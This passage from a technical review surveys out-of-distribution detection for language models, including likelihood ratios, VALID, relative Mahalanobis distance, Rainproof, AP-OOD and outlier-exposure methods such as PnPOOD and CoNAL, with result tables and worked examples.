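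**Spam.** With the smaller Llama 2 fine-tuned only on legitimate messages, the likelihood ratio detected spam in the Enron emails with an AUROC of 99.1, compared with 72.1 for raw probability. On text messages, raw probability did better, scoring 96.0 to the ratio's 86.6. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to deliberate misspellings, which violate the assumption that OOD inputs are ordinary language.

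Length is another possible explanation, because spam text messages tend to be longer than legitimate ones, and raw probability penalises long messages. *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) tested a different score, based on how embeddings change across layers, and found that its AUROC on text-message spam fell from 91.9 to 53.0 when the spam and legitimate messages had similar lengths. Repeating that check with raw probability and the likelihood ratio would show how much each result depends on length.

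When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the second model on spam, the AUROC was at least 99.4 on all four spam datasets. This fits the theory, since the second model then approximates the true OOD distribution.

A question may be too short to reveal its domain, so Zhang and colleagues also had the fine-tuned model answer it and computed the likelihood ratio on the answer. They used versions of Llama 2 specialised in mathematics, law and medicine. The OOD inputs included factual questions from SQuAD and questions about everyday physical tasks from PIQA. The table gives AUROC for the 7-billion-parameter models.

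| Specialised model | OOD data | Question | Answer | Question and answer | Answer given question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | SQuAD | 11.2 | 54.6 | 53.6 | 68.8 |
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | PIQA | 97.6 | 96.1 | 99.8 | 99.4 |
| Law | SQuAD | 24.6 | 90.8 | 20.5 | 39.2 |
| Law | PIQA | 92.4 | 99.2 | 85.4 | 0.5 |
| Medicine | SQuAD | 90.2 | 79.4 | 89.7 | 57.6 |
| Medicine | PIQA | 100.0 | 86.1 | 100.0 | 24.7 |

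Zhang and colleagues conclude that the ratio for the answer alone is consistently the best. It is the safest of the four versions because it never falls far below chance, but another version beats it in four of these six rows. Without OOD examples, an operator could not know which version to choose.

Short questions do not explain the reversals either, because uninformative inputs would produce an AUROC near 50. An AUROC of 11.2 means that the mathematics model usually scored SQuAD questions as more familiar than its own problems. Fine-tuning may have trained the model to predict answers without making the questions more probable. If it slightly lowered the probability of every question token, the reductions would add up most in long mathematics problems. This could explain the SQuAD result, but not obviously the PIQA result.

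### When the base model already knows the domain

The ratio relies on fine-tuning to make ID texts more probable. If the base model has already learned the domain well, fine-tuning may make them only slightly more probable. At the extreme, if the base and fine-tuned models are identical, every text scores 0.

Knowing a domain is different from specialising in it, however. Suppose the base model's distribution is a mixture that gives the domain a share $w$ and all other text the rest, and the fine-tuned model matches the domain perfectly. Then

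$$\frac{p_0(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)} = w + (1-w)\,\frac{p_{\text{other}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)}$$

For any $w$ below 1, the left side rises whenever $p_{\text{other}}/p_{\text{in}}$ rises. With perfect models, what the base model has learned about the domain would therefore not change the ranking of the texts.

Including the domain in the mixture compresses the scores, because no text can score below $\log w$, where $w$ is the domain's share of the mixture. ID texts can score as low as −6.9 if the domain is a thousandth of the mixture, but only −0.7 if it is half. Models' errors in estimating log-probabilities can add up to several units over a long text and hide such a small difference.

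Incomplete specialisation also compresses the range of scores, by limiting how high OOD text can score. If the fine-tuned model still assigns 1% of its probability to the base model's other text, no OOD text can score above about 4.6 ($\log 100$). Light fine-tuning of a capable general model could easily leave that much probability on other text.

Zhang and colleagues tested two sizes of Llama 2. The larger model did no better on CLINC150 (91.5 against 91.7) and did worse on three of the four spam datasets when trained without spam. Stronger base models may therefore weaken the ratio, but the evidence is indirect because the study did not vary how well the base model knew the domain. The uniform LoRA settings could also have suited the smaller model better. Newer base models have probably seen more text from any given domain, so results from 2023 models may not apply to them.

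One remedy is to compare the general model with a specialist that has never learned anything else. Emde and colleagues train a small model $G$ from scratch on the target domain and use it to check answers from a large model $L$. Their method, VALID, works as follows:

1. The large model generates an answer $y$ of $N$ tokens to the prompt $x$.
2. The system computes $\frac{1}{N}\log_2\frac{L(y\mid x)}{G(y)}$ and returns the answer if the result is at most $k$.
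3. Otherwise it tries again, up to $T$ times in all, and then declines to answer.

The large model may be better than $G$ even within the domain, which raises the ratio for every answer. Detection still works if $G$ is much worse outside the domain than inside it.

The check also limits how likely the system is to return any particular answer. The system accepts $y$ only if $L(y\mid x)\le 2^{kN}G(y)$, so the probability of returning it within $T$ attempts is at most $T\,2^{kN}G(y)$. Suppose $k$ is 5, the system makes one attempt, and $G$ gives an off-topic answer of 20 tokens an average probability of $2^{-10}$ per token. The limit is then $2^{100}\times 2^{-200}=2^{-100}$. A malicious prompt cannot raise this limit, because $G(y)$ does not depend on the prompt.

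For medical questions, Emde and colleagues paired the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 with a 184-million-parameter specialist model. The best threshold rejected 99% of off-topic reference answers and 1% of medical ones. The unrestricted model scored 73.4% on a medical benchmark. Guaranteeing that every off-topic answer in the test set had a probability of at most $10^{-5}$ reduced the score to 66.7%, and tightening the bound to $10^{-10}$ reduced it to 47.7%.

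Because the specialist $G$ evaluates only the answer and not the prompt, the system can also miss off-topic exchanges. "Once a year" is a reasonable answer from a tax adviser's chatbot to a question about filing returns. If a user asks the same chatbot how often to shower, the system may accept "Once a year" again.

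## Detection in models that summarise and translate

Summarisers and translators are conditional language models, which generate an output text one token at a time from an input text $x$.

Most detectors built for classifiers cannot be applied directly to models that summarise or translate. These models have no class labels, so a developer cannot fit one mean per class or use a single top probability. A detector can compute MSP or energy at each token and average the results, but the model selects each token from tens of thousands of vocabulary entries. When summarising an ordinary article, it may divide its probability among several good wordings, so the top probability can be low even though the article is familiar.

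Mistakes also accumulate. If a model has a 2% chance of making a mistake at each token, independently of the others, the chance of at least one mistake in 30 tokens is about 45%. In practice, mistakes are not independent, because the model conditions each token on the mistakes it has already made.

A model's output can also help show that an input is out of distribution. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) gave CNN and Daily Mail articles to a summariser fine-tuned on BBC news. For an article about a man who jumped into a creek to flee the police, and another about a potato crisp shaped like a skull, the model's entire summary was "All images are copyrighted". The model had probably memorised this sentence from its training summaries and, if so, could generate it with low perplexity.

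### Relative Mahalanobis distance

Ren, who also led the 2019 work on likelihood ratios for DNA, looked for a score that would use the summariser's or translator's own embeddings. The model computes these anyway, so the detector adds very little work. The input embedding $z$ is the average of the encoder's final-layer vectors $h_i$ over the $L$ input tokens, and the output embedding $w$ is the average of the decoder's final-layer vectors $g_t$ over the $T$ output tokens:

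$$z = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} h_i \qquad\qquad w = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t$$

The detector then needs four Gaussians, two for the task and two for text in general:

1. Run the model on training pairs, such as articles with their human-written summaries. Fit one Gaussian to the input embeddings and another to the embeddings of the human-written outputs.
2. Run the model on a large, varied collection of background text and let it generate its own outputs. Fit a Gaussian to these inputs and another to these outputs.
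3. For a new text, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance (MD) to the task Gaussian and to the matching background Gaussian, and subtract.

The result is the relative Mahalanobis distance (RMD):

$$\text{RMD}(z) = \text{MD}(z;\mu,\Sigma) - \text{MD}(z;\mu_0,\Sigma_0)$$

Here $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ describe the task text and $\mu_0$ and $\Sigma_0$ the background. The output version replaces $z$ with $w$. The model generates the background outputs, so nobody has to write summaries of random web pages. These outputs also contain the defects the model produces on unfamiliar text, which sharpens the contrast with good summaries.

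Suppose a news article lies at a distance of 900 from the task text and 950 from the background, so its RMD is −50. A chat transcript lies at 820 from the task text and 700 from the background, so its RMD is +120. The plain Mahalanobis score would rank the article as more suspicious because 900 is more than 820. RMD reverses the order because the transcript is much closer to general text than to news, while the article is far from both.

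RMD is a likelihood ratio computed on embeddings instead of tokens. Writing $p$ and $p_0$ for the two Gaussian densities,

$$\text{RMD}(z) = 2\log\frac{p_0(z)}{p(z)} + \log\frac{|\Sigma_0|}{|\Sigma|}$$

The last term is the same for every text, so it shifts the zero point without changing the ranking. Ren and colleagues read a negative score as relatively in-distribution and a positive one as OOD, which can be wrong. Suppose the embeddings have 512 dimensions and the two Gaussians share a mean, but the background has 10% more variance in every direction. The average scores are then 512 − 465 = 47 for task texts and 563 − 512 = 51 for background texts, so both are positive even though the task texts are in-distribution. It is safer to set the threshold using held-out ID texts, as with any other score.

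### Logistic regression on the same embeddings

A developer who has collected background text can take the more direct approach of training a classifier to distinguish it from task text. Ren and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the embeddings and used its logit for "background" as the OOD score.

The two approaches are closely related. If both sets of embeddings are Gaussian and equally common, Bayes' rule gives the log odds that a text comes from the background:

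$$\log\frac{p(\text{background}\mid z)}{p(\text{task}\mid z)} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{RMD}(z) + \text{constant}$$

If the two covariance matrices are also equal, the squared terms in RMD cancel and leave a linear function of $z$, the form used in logistic regression.

A one-dimensional example shows the difference. Suppose the task text is centred on 0 and the background on 4, both with a variance of 1. RMD is then $x^2-(x-4)^2 = 8x-16$, which is linear in $x$. A text at −10 is ten standard deviations from the task mean, yet it scores −96 and so looks more in-distribution than a typical task text at 0, which scores −16. If the background has a variance of 4 instead, RMD becomes $x^2-(x-4)^2/4$. The text at −10 then scores 51, compared with −4 for the typical text, and a detector would flag it.

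RMD can represent boundaries that logistic regression cannot. But it has to estimate two large covariance matrices, and it fits each set of texts separately, whereas logistic regression adjusts its weights only to tell the two sets apart.

### Results for a news summariser

The summariser was PEGASUS, a 2020 encoder-decoder model, fine-tuned on XSum, a dataset of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. Ren and colleagues fitted the Gaussians to 10,000 XSum examples and 10,000 web pages from C4, a large crawl of English text. The near-OOD data came from two news collections, one of CNN and Daily Mail articles and the other, Newsroom, drawn from 38 publications. The far-OOD data included Reddit stories and SAMSum, a set of casual chats. Both news collections shared many more word sequences with XSum than the far-OOD datasets did, which supported this grouping.

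The table gives AUROC in percent. It leaves out a further far-OOD dataset, ForumSum, whose retraction Hofmann and colleagues report.

| Score | CNN/DailyMail | Newsroom | Reddit | SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the output | 42.4 | 66.5 | 90.9 | 85.1 |
| Mahalanobis, input | 65.1 | 79.9 | 97.4 | 99.5 |
| Mahalanobis, output | 94.4 | 93.3 | 98.5 | 98.5 |
| RMD, input | 82.8 | 93.0 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
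| RMD, output | 95.8 | 96.2 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| Logistic regression, input | 99.7 | 95.9 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Logistic regression, output | 98.9 | 98.2 | 100.0 | 99.7 |

Perplexity was worse than guessing on CNN/DailyMail, because the model usually gave its summaries of these articles a higher probability per token than its summaries of BBC articles. Averaging MSP or energy over the output tokens also did worse than guessing, with AUROCs of 34.3 and 46.0. Almost any distance worked well enough for chats and Reddit stories, so the choice of score matters mainly for news from other publishers.

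On those two datasets, RMD worked better with output embeddings than with input embeddings. Ren and colleagues suggest that failed summaries, which may be repetitive or irrelevant, look very different from human-written ones. However, a detector that uses output embeddings can only run after the system has generated a summary, whereas one that uses input embeddings can reject the input before then.

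Logistic regression outperformed RMD on both news datasets, most clearly when it used the input. However, it was poor at distinguishing small shifts from large ones. Its scores for other publishers' news largely overlapped with its scores for chats, while RMD's scores for the news fell between those for XSum and the chats. RMD would therefore be more useful for accepting slightly unfamiliar articles while rejecting very unfamiliar ones.

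When Hofmann and colleagues repeated the CNN/DailyMail test in 2026, they got similar results for RMD (81.4 with the input and 93.4 with the output) and for logistic regression. But the plain Mahalanobis score on the output was 62.7, far below the 94.4 in the table. Their algorithm takes its training embeddings from generated summaries instead of human-written ones, which may account for the gap.

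### Legal text and the translator

For translation, Ren and colleagues trained a small Transformer on English–French sentence pairs from WMT15, a translation competition. They fitted the Gaussians to 100,000 of these pairs and 100,000 pairs from ParaCrawl, a web crawl. The table gives the AUROC of scores computed on the input, and of output perplexity for comparison. The last column gives average translation quality as measured by BLEURT, a learned metric that runs from 0 to 1. Translations of held-back ID sentences averaged 0.674.

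| OOD data | Perplexity | Mahalanobis | RMD | Logistic regression | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal texts | 39.2 | 51.1 | 38.9 | 48.5 | 0.781 |
| News from 2014 | 57.0 | 53.4 | 79.8 | 86.4 | 0.731 |
| News discussions from 2015 | 49.4 | 67.0 | 86.3 | 90.4 | 0.671 |
| Medical texts | 36.3 | 70.4 | 84.0 | 81.3 | 0.643 |
| IT manuals and software | 34.3 | 82.8 | 95.9 | 92.8 | 0.588 |
| Reddit comments | 63.3 | 66.8 | 94.3 | 96.3 | 0.565 |
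| Subtitles | 35.9 | 90.0 | 96.9 | 95.0 | 0.552 |
| Koran | 65.7 | 73.7 | 95.7 | 96.3 | 0.491 |

Ren and colleagues tried nine scores for detecting legal text as out-of-distribution, and none worked reliably. Seven did worse than chance, and the best reached only 51.1. Yet the model translated legal text better than any other text they tested, including held-out sentences from its own training distribution.

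Word overlap with the training data may explain this. Of the distinct words in the legal sentences, 48.8% also occur in a sample of the training data, compared with 45.4% for held-back training sentences. The benchmark counts legal text as OOD because it comes from another collection, but the translator had evidently learned to handle very similar language. A detector that flagged legal text would have had a higher AUROC, but it would have withheld the best translations from users. Elsewhere in the table, RMD does roughly what an operator would want, with higher AUROCs on texts that the model translates badly.

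The choice of background text usually made little difference. Replacing ParaCrawl with sentences from C4 changed the AUROC of input RMD by at most about five points, except on legal text, where it fell from 38.9 to 26.9.

The perplexity results are less certain. Hofmann and colleagues trained the same kind of translator on the same data and found perplexity competitive with the distance scores, with an AUROC of 91.3 on both IT text and subtitles. Ren and colleagues had found values below 36 on both. Hofmann and colleagues argue that perplexity suits translation because the source sentence largely fixes the wording, while a summary can take many valid forms. That may explain why perplexity does better on translation than on summarisation, but not why two English–French translators gave opposite results. One possible cause is the amount of training, since Ren's model trained for 2 million steps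 and Hofmann's for 100,000.

### Selective generation

The legal texts are a reason to question whether a system should filter by unfamiliarity at all if its users care about the quality of the output. In the alternative, which Ren and colleagues call selective generation, the system predicts how good an output will be and shows it if the prediction is high enough. Otherwise it abstains, for example by hiding the summary.

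To measure quality, the researchers had three crowd workers rate each summary from 1 to 5 and took the median. They did this for 100 summaries from each of four datasets. Automatic measures can underrate summaries of unfamiliar data. ROUGE-1, which counts words shared with a reference summary, was half as high on CNN/DailyMail as on XSum, largely because CNN/DailyMail's reference summaries run to several sentences. The human ratings were only about a tenth lower.

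The researchers then used Kendall's rank correlation to compare each score with the ratings. This is the share of summary pairs that the score and the rating put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties, a correlation of 0.3 means they agree on 65% of pairs.

| Data | Average rating (out of 5) | Perplexity | Output RMD | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
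| XSum (ID) | 3.5 | 0.256 | 0.053 | 0.250 |
| CNN/DailyMail | 3.1 | 0.186 | 0.177 | 0.350 |
| Reddit | 2.3 | 0.081 | 0.214 | 0.168 |
| SAMSum | 1.9 | 0.068 | 0.314 | 0.237 |
| All four together | | 0.300 | 0.385 | 0.415 |

Perplexity predicted quality fairly well on BBC articles but barely on chats, and RMD showed the opposite pattern. Ren and colleagues connect this to two kinds of uncertainty. In their account, perplexity mainly reflects ambiguity in the task itself (aleatoric uncertainty), while distance reflects a lack of relevant training data (epistemic uncertainty).

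Perplexity and RMD have different scales, so Ren and colleagues converted each score to a percentile rank and added the two ranks. For example, a summary at the 20th percentile for perplexity and the 90th for RMD totals 110, while one at the 50th and 40th totals 90, so the system would hide the first summary before the second. Across all four datasets, the combined score had a correlation of 0.415, compared with 0.300 for perplexity alone. It put about 71% of pairs in the right order, up from about 65%.

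Part of that gain comes from recognising which dataset a text belongs to. The clearest example is RMD computed on the input, whose correlation with quality was between −0.03 and 0.13 within each dataset but 0.336 when all four were pooled, because it separates chats from news and the model summarises chats badly. A system that receives only BBC articles would gain nothing from the combination (see the first row of the table). The improvement on CNN/DailyMail, from 0.186 to 0.350, is more encouraging because it comes from a single source, but it was measured on only 100 summaries, which gives each correlation a standard error of roughly 0.07.

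For translation, combining perplexity with input RMD raised the pooled correlation with BLEURT from 0.286 to 0.361. RMD alone managed only 0.195.

Ren and colleagues also simulated the filter by discarding the worst-scoring outputs first and tracking the average quality of the rest. With the combined score, the filter discarded the Reddit stories and chats first and kept nearly all the XSum and CNN/DailyMail articles until it had discarded about 30% of the total. Among the translations, it discarded the Koran, the subtitles and the Reddit comments early. It kept the legal text until nearly the end, which is correct for selective generation but a failure for OOD detection.

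An operator can also check which part of a document caused a high OOD score. Ren and colleagues removed one sentence at a time and measured how much the score fell. If an article scores 40 with a sentence and 10 without it, that sentence contributes 30. In one news article, this method picked out some tweets with emojis that the website had embedded in the text.

### Detection from output probabilities alone

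RMD needs the model's hidden vectors, which companies that sell access to a model often do not expose. *RAINPROOF* (Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo, 2022) presents a detector of the same name that needs only the model's output probabilities. It uses the whole distribution over the next token, $p_t$, not just the probability of the chosen token.

The simplest version measures how far each distribution lies from the uniform distribution $u$, which gives every token in the vocabulary $V$ the same probability, and averages over the output. The measure is the Rényi divergence:

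$$D_\alpha(p\,\|\,u) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log\sum_{i\in V} p_i^{\alpha}\,u_i^{1-\alpha}$$

The constant $\alpha$ controls how much the unlikely tokens count, and Darrin and colleagues recommend 0.5. With a vocabulary of four tokens, a uniform prediction has a divergence of 0, the prediction (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) has 0.23, and complete certainty has 1.39. The divergence rises with the model's confidence, yet they describe it as a measure of uncertainty and flag inputs with high values. The direction is worth checking before implementing the formula. It is not obvious whether to flag high or low values, since a translation model may be very confident when it copies words from an unknown language.

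A second version uses ID examples. It averages the next-token distributions over each output to get a single distribution $\bar p(x)$, does the same for a reference set $R$ of training inputs, and takes the distance to the nearest one:

$$s(x) = \min_{r\in R} D_\alpha\big(\bar p(r)\,\|\,\bar p(x)\big)$$

About 1,200 reference examples were enough. The nearest example can also help a person understand the decision. When a model that translates from Spanish received the Catalan sentence "Austràlia no és Àustria" ("Australia isn't Austria"), the nearest example was "La vida no es fácil" ("Life isn't easy"), which has the same structure.

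Darrin and colleagues tested both versions on three kinds of shift. For language shifts, they gave translation models a neighbouring language, such as Catalan or Portuguese instead of Spanish, or Afrikaans instead of Dutch. For domain shifts, they used medical and parliamentary text. For dialogue shifts, they tested a chatbot trained on task-oriented conversations on other kinds, such as meetings and small talk. The table gives AUROC in percent.

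| Score | Language | Domain | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainproof without references | 95 | 85 | 79 |
| Rainproof with references | 88 | 86 | 86 |
| Mahalanobis | 92 | 78 | 84 |
| Energy | 89 | 79 | 65 |
| MSP | 87 | 79 | 66 |
| Perplexity | 78 | 73 | 65 |

A version of Rainproof did best in each column, but no single version did best in all of them. The comparison does not include RMD, which is a stronger baseline than the plain Mahalanobis distance. Darrin and colleagues argue that one Gaussian is a poor fit for a translator's ID embeddings, because they form several clusters and, without class labels, there is no obvious way to give each cluster its own mean.

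The results were weaker on larger models. Darrin and colleagues asked BLOOMZ, a multilingual model trained to follow instructions, to translate into English. BLOOMZ had been trained on little or no German, and Rainproof's AUROC for distinguishing German inputs from inputs in familiar languages was 71 with references and 58 without. They also tested NLLB, a translation model for about 200 languages, by labelling inputs with the wrong source language. Perplexity detected these inputs best, with an AUROC of 80.

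### Whether detection improves the translations

Darrin and colleagues also measured how filtering affects the quality of the remaining translations. They set each threshold to reject about 20% of ID texts and scored the translations that were left by BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Filter | Domain-shifted texts | Language-shifted texts | All texts, including ID |
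|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.3 | 18.3 | 48.1 |
| Perplexity | 47.5 | 22.4 | 55.3 |
| Rainproof without references | 46.2 | 33.6 | 54.8 |
| Rainproof with references | 37.4 | 24.7 | 51.0 |
| Mahalanobis | 43.1 | 20.6 | 50.3 |

Better detection did not reliably lead to better translations. Rainproof with references removed 63% of the domain-shifted texts, but translation quality on the texts it kept fell by 5.9 points. For example, suppose three OOD texts have translation scores of 60, 45 and 25, which average 43.3. A detector that removes the first two catches most of the OOD texts but keeps the worst translation, so the average falls to 25.

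Perplexity was the weakest detector on domain shifts but produced the largest overall gain, 7.2 points. A perfect OOD detector, which would remove every OOD text and keep every ID text, would have raised the average by only 5.6 points, to about 53.7. Perplexity did better because it also removed ID texts that the model had translated badly.

Darrin and colleagues nevertheless prefer Rainproof without references, which gained 6.7 points and was much better at detection. They argue that perplexity tends to discard the OOD texts that the model handles well. One of their three quality measures supports this, but the BLEU scores do not, since the OOD texts that passed the perplexity filter scored better than average. Rainproof is the better filter for keeping Catalan text out of a Spanish translation model, for example, but perplexity is simpler and gives slightly better translations on average.

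### Replacing the average with attention

RMD and the logistic regression both start from the average of a text's token vectors, which can hide an outlier. For example, if each token's vector were a single number, an ID text with tokens at 1 and −1 and an OOD text with tokens at 5 and −5 would both average 0.

Hofmann and colleagues' method, AP-OOD, replaces the plain average with attention pooling, a weighted average whose weights depend on the tokens. For a text with token vectors $Z = (z_1,\dots,z_S)$ and a learned vector $q$,

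$$\text{pool}(Z,q) = \sum_{s=1}^{S} a_s z_s, \qquad a_s = \frac{e^{\beta\,q\cdot z_s}}{\sum_{r=1}^{S} e^{\beta\,q\cdot z_r}}$$

With $q = 1$ and $\beta = 1$, the tokens at 1 and −1 get weights of 0.88 and 0.12, giving a pooled value of 0.76. The tokens at 5 and −5 get weights of almost exactly 1 and 0, giving a pooled value of 5.00, so the texts are now easy to separate.

AP-OOD learns $M$ such vectors and compares each text with the pooled tokens of the whole training set, $\tilde Z$:

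$$d^2(Z) = \sum_{j=1}^{M}\big(q_j\cdot\text{pool}(Z,q_j) - q_j\cdot\text{pool}(\tilde Z,q_j)\big)^2$$

When $\beta$ is 0, every token gets the same weight. If there are also as many vectors as embedding dimensions, and the texts are equally long, the formula can reproduce the ordinary Mahalanobis distance, so AP-OOD generalises that distance. Training minimises the average of $d^2$ over ID texts minus $\sum_j\log\lVert q_j\rVert^2$. Without the second term, the vectors could shrink to zero, which would make $d^2$ zero for every text. Training does not change the summariser or translator.

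If background text is available, AP-OOD can also learn to assign it large distances. This version is the fair comparison with RMD, which also needs background text. Hofmann and colleagues used 100,000 ID examples for each task, with 10,000 background examples for the summariser and 100,000 for the translator. The table gives the news summariser's FPR95 in percent.

| Score | CNN/DailyMail | Newsroom | Mean of four datasets |
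|---|---|---|---|
| RMD, input | 62.6 | 28.4 | 22.8 |
| Logistic regression, input | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| AP-OOD, input | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| RMD, output | 25.2 | 8.7 | 8.7 |
| Logistic regression, output | 5.8 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| AP-OOD, output | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

AP-OOD almost eliminated the errors, but so did logistic regression on plain averages, so most of RMD's errors on this task come from how it compares the averages rather than from the averaging. Attention matters more when there is no background text to train on, where AP-OOD accepted far fewer OOD inputs than the Mahalanobis score did.

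Hofmann and colleagues could not compute RMD with fewer than 1,024 examples of background text, because the covariance matrix then has no inverse. On Reddit stories and chats, the other methods were nearly perfect with as few as eight examples.

Detection remained harder for translation. With the input embeddings, the mean AUROC over eight OOD datasets was 88.3 for AP-OOD, 84.7 for logistic regression and 79.2 for RMD, but AP-OOD still accepted 49% of OOD sentences at the usual threshold. On legal text, its AUROC was 60.3, compared with 30.1 for RMD. It is doubtful that this benchmark improvement would help users, because Ren's translator handled such text well. Hofmann and colleagues measured only detection, so it is unknown whether AP-OOD's rejections would improve the summaries and translations that users see.

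Hofmann and colleagues trained the version without background text on ID texts alone, but they chose its settings by how well it detected a sample of background text. An operator with no outliers would have to guess these settings, and the choice affects detection. In a separate test on the summariser's inputs, FPR95 on CNN/DailyMail was 11% with $\beta$ at 0.25 and 63% with $\beta$ at 2.

AP-OOD also works on decoder-only models, although the gain was smaller. Its mean AUROC over five OOD datasets was 86.7 on Pythia-160M, with the Pile as ID data, compared with 77.6 for perplexity and 67.8 for the Mahalanobis score. AP-OOD still accepted 56% of the OOD texts, while perplexity accepted 59%.

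## Generating artificial outliers for training

RMD and one version of AP-OOD fit a detector to background text but leave the summariser or translator unchanged. A developer can also use such text to train a classifier, a method Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) call outlier exposure in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*. They trained classifiers to make low-confidence predictions on a collection of known outliers, expecting this to lower confidence on other unfamiliar inputs too.

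### Outlier exposure

The method adds a second term to the usual cross-entropy loss. With $K$ classes, labelled ID texts $(x,y)$ and outliers $x'$, the classifier minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{ID}}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{out}}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x')\Big]$$

The second term is lowest when the classifier gives every class the same probability. For a film-review classifier, a question that gets 0.97 for "positive" adds 1.77 to this term, while one that gets 0.5 for each label adds 0.69, the minimum. After training, the ordinary MSP score should separate familiar from unfamiliar texts better.

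For text, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich used small recurrent networks, which predate the transformer, with Wikipedia sentences as the outliers. They tested on OOD texts from other sources. In this table, false alarms are the share of ID texts flagged when the threshold is set to catch 90% of OOD texts.

| ID data | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, with outlier exposure | False alarms, MSP | False alarms, with outlier exposure |
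|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 82.7 | 97.7 | 42.4 | 4.9 |
| TREC | 82.1 | 99.3 | 43.5 | 0.8 |
| SST | 61.6 | 89.3 | 74.9 | 27.3 |

Using old books from Project Gutenberg in place of Wikipedia gave almost the same AUROC on SST, 90.1.

The gain is much smaller when the OOD texts resemble the ID data. Xu, Ren and Jia (2022), in *Contrastive Novelty-Augmented Learning*, applied outlier exposure with Wikipedia text to BERT and tested it on classes held out from the same dataset. Average AUROC rose only from 71.1 to 74.6. Outliers like those the system will meet would work better, but nobody knows in advance what they will be. Even a large, varied collection of general text can be hard to find. Hofmann and colleagues give the example of translating from a less widely spoken language.

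### Why near outliers should teach more

Suppose a detector reduces each text to one number, and ID texts lie between 0 and 1. If the training outliers lie near 100, any threshold between 1 and 100 separates the two groups, so training does not determine whether the detector accepts a text at 5. Outliers at 2 would force the threshold to lie between 1 and 2.

Distant outliers also tend to differ from ID texts in trivial ways. If all of them contain the same odd spacing around punctuation, the network can learn to recognise the spacing and ignore the content. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich found that editing the outliers to look more like the ID data made their text detectors significantly better.

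Outliers that are close to the in-distribution data are not enough on their own, however. Giving more weight to the hardest outliers improved detection of the hardest anomalies but made the detector slightly worse at spotting plain noise. Variety also mattered. For a photo classifier, increasing the number of outlier classes from 10 to 30 raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 78.5 to 85.1, but adding more classes hardly helped.

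Their early results with artificial outliers were discouraging. A classifier trained on noisy copies of ID images memorised the noise pattern and failed to detect new kinds of outliers. They also tried a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to produce images near the classifier's decision boundary. Training on these images raised the false alarm rate on CIFAR-10 from 32.3% to 37.3%, although AUROC improved slightly. Adding real outliers then cut the rate to 11.8%. They did not try the method on text because GANs could not generate text reliably.

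Language models removed that obstacle. A developer can give a model a condition, such as a topic or class name, together with samples of the ID format. Ideally, the model then writes a text with the same background features as the ID data but a different meaning, so the developer can choose the semantic shift.

### Steering GPT-2 with word lists

PnPOOD (Rawat, Hebbalaguppe and Vig, 2021) is an early system of this kind. GPT-2 continues the first two tokens of an ID text while a steering method raises the probability of words on a list. In the paper's example, the opening "This article" comes from an article about Unix systems, the list contains words such as "astronomy" and "climate", and GPT-2 writes a sentence about global warming. Some outputs strayed too far from the ID texts, so the system keeps only those whose BERT embeddings lie near the edge of the ID cluster. The classifier then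 trains on these outputs with the outlier-exposure loss.

Rawat and colleagues tested it on three subject areas from 20 Newsgroups. Each of the six pairings used one area as ID data and another as OOD data. For comparison, they ran ordinary outlier exposure with real posts about science and religion. The table shows averages over the six pairings, with false alarms measured as in the previous table.

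| Training | Mean AUROC | Mean false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, scored by MSP | 63.8 | 69.2 |
| Outlier exposure with real posts | 87.0 | 28.2 |
| PnPOOD | 90.2 | 21.5 |

Most of the improvement came from training on outliers at all. Replacing real posts with generated ones added about three points.

PnPOOD still requires someone to collect OOD texts before it can generate more, because its word lists come from the out-of-domain dataset. The published example uses science words, and science was not one of the test subjects, so the system may not have been given words from the test topics. But this is unclear, because Rawat and colleagues use the same symbol for the data that supplies the words and for the test domains.

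### Inventing new classes

Xu, Ren and Jia avoid this requirement by having a language model propose the new classes. Their method, CoNAL, works as follows:

1. Give GPT-3 an instruction such as "Generate a diverse list of news genres", followed by the known class names, and let it continue the list. Repeat this five times and pool the results.
2. Use a thesaurus to remove synonyms of the known classes.
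3. Show GPT-J, a smaller model, one labelled example from each known class and then a randomly chosen new class name. GPT-J writes a text to match.
4. Repeat the third step to produce 100,000 texts, and train the classifier on them alongside the real data.

In one test, the classifier trained on three of the four AG News classes and never saw the fourth, business headlines. The generated outliers included a food headline about making a fried sausage slider. The language models might have seen examples of the held-out class in pretraining, so the researchers deleted that class's name whenever GPT-3 proposed it.

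Some generated texts will belong to a known class by accident. Outlier exposure handles these badly because it trains the classifier to give every class equal probability on them. Suppose sports is one of four classes, and there are four generated sports headlines, labelled as outliers, for every real one. If the classifier cannot tell them apart and each text counts equally, its loss is lowest when it gives sports a probability of (1 + 4 × 0.25)/5 = 0.4 and each other class 0.2. The real headlines get the same probabilities, so a small error can change the predicted class.

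CoNAL's contrastive confidence loss only requires generated texts to receive less confidence than real ones. Writing $c(x)=\max_k p_k(x)$ for the top probability, the classifier minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{ID}}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{ID}},\,x'\sim D_{\text{gen}}}\big[\max\big(0,\;c(x')-c(x)\big)\big]$$

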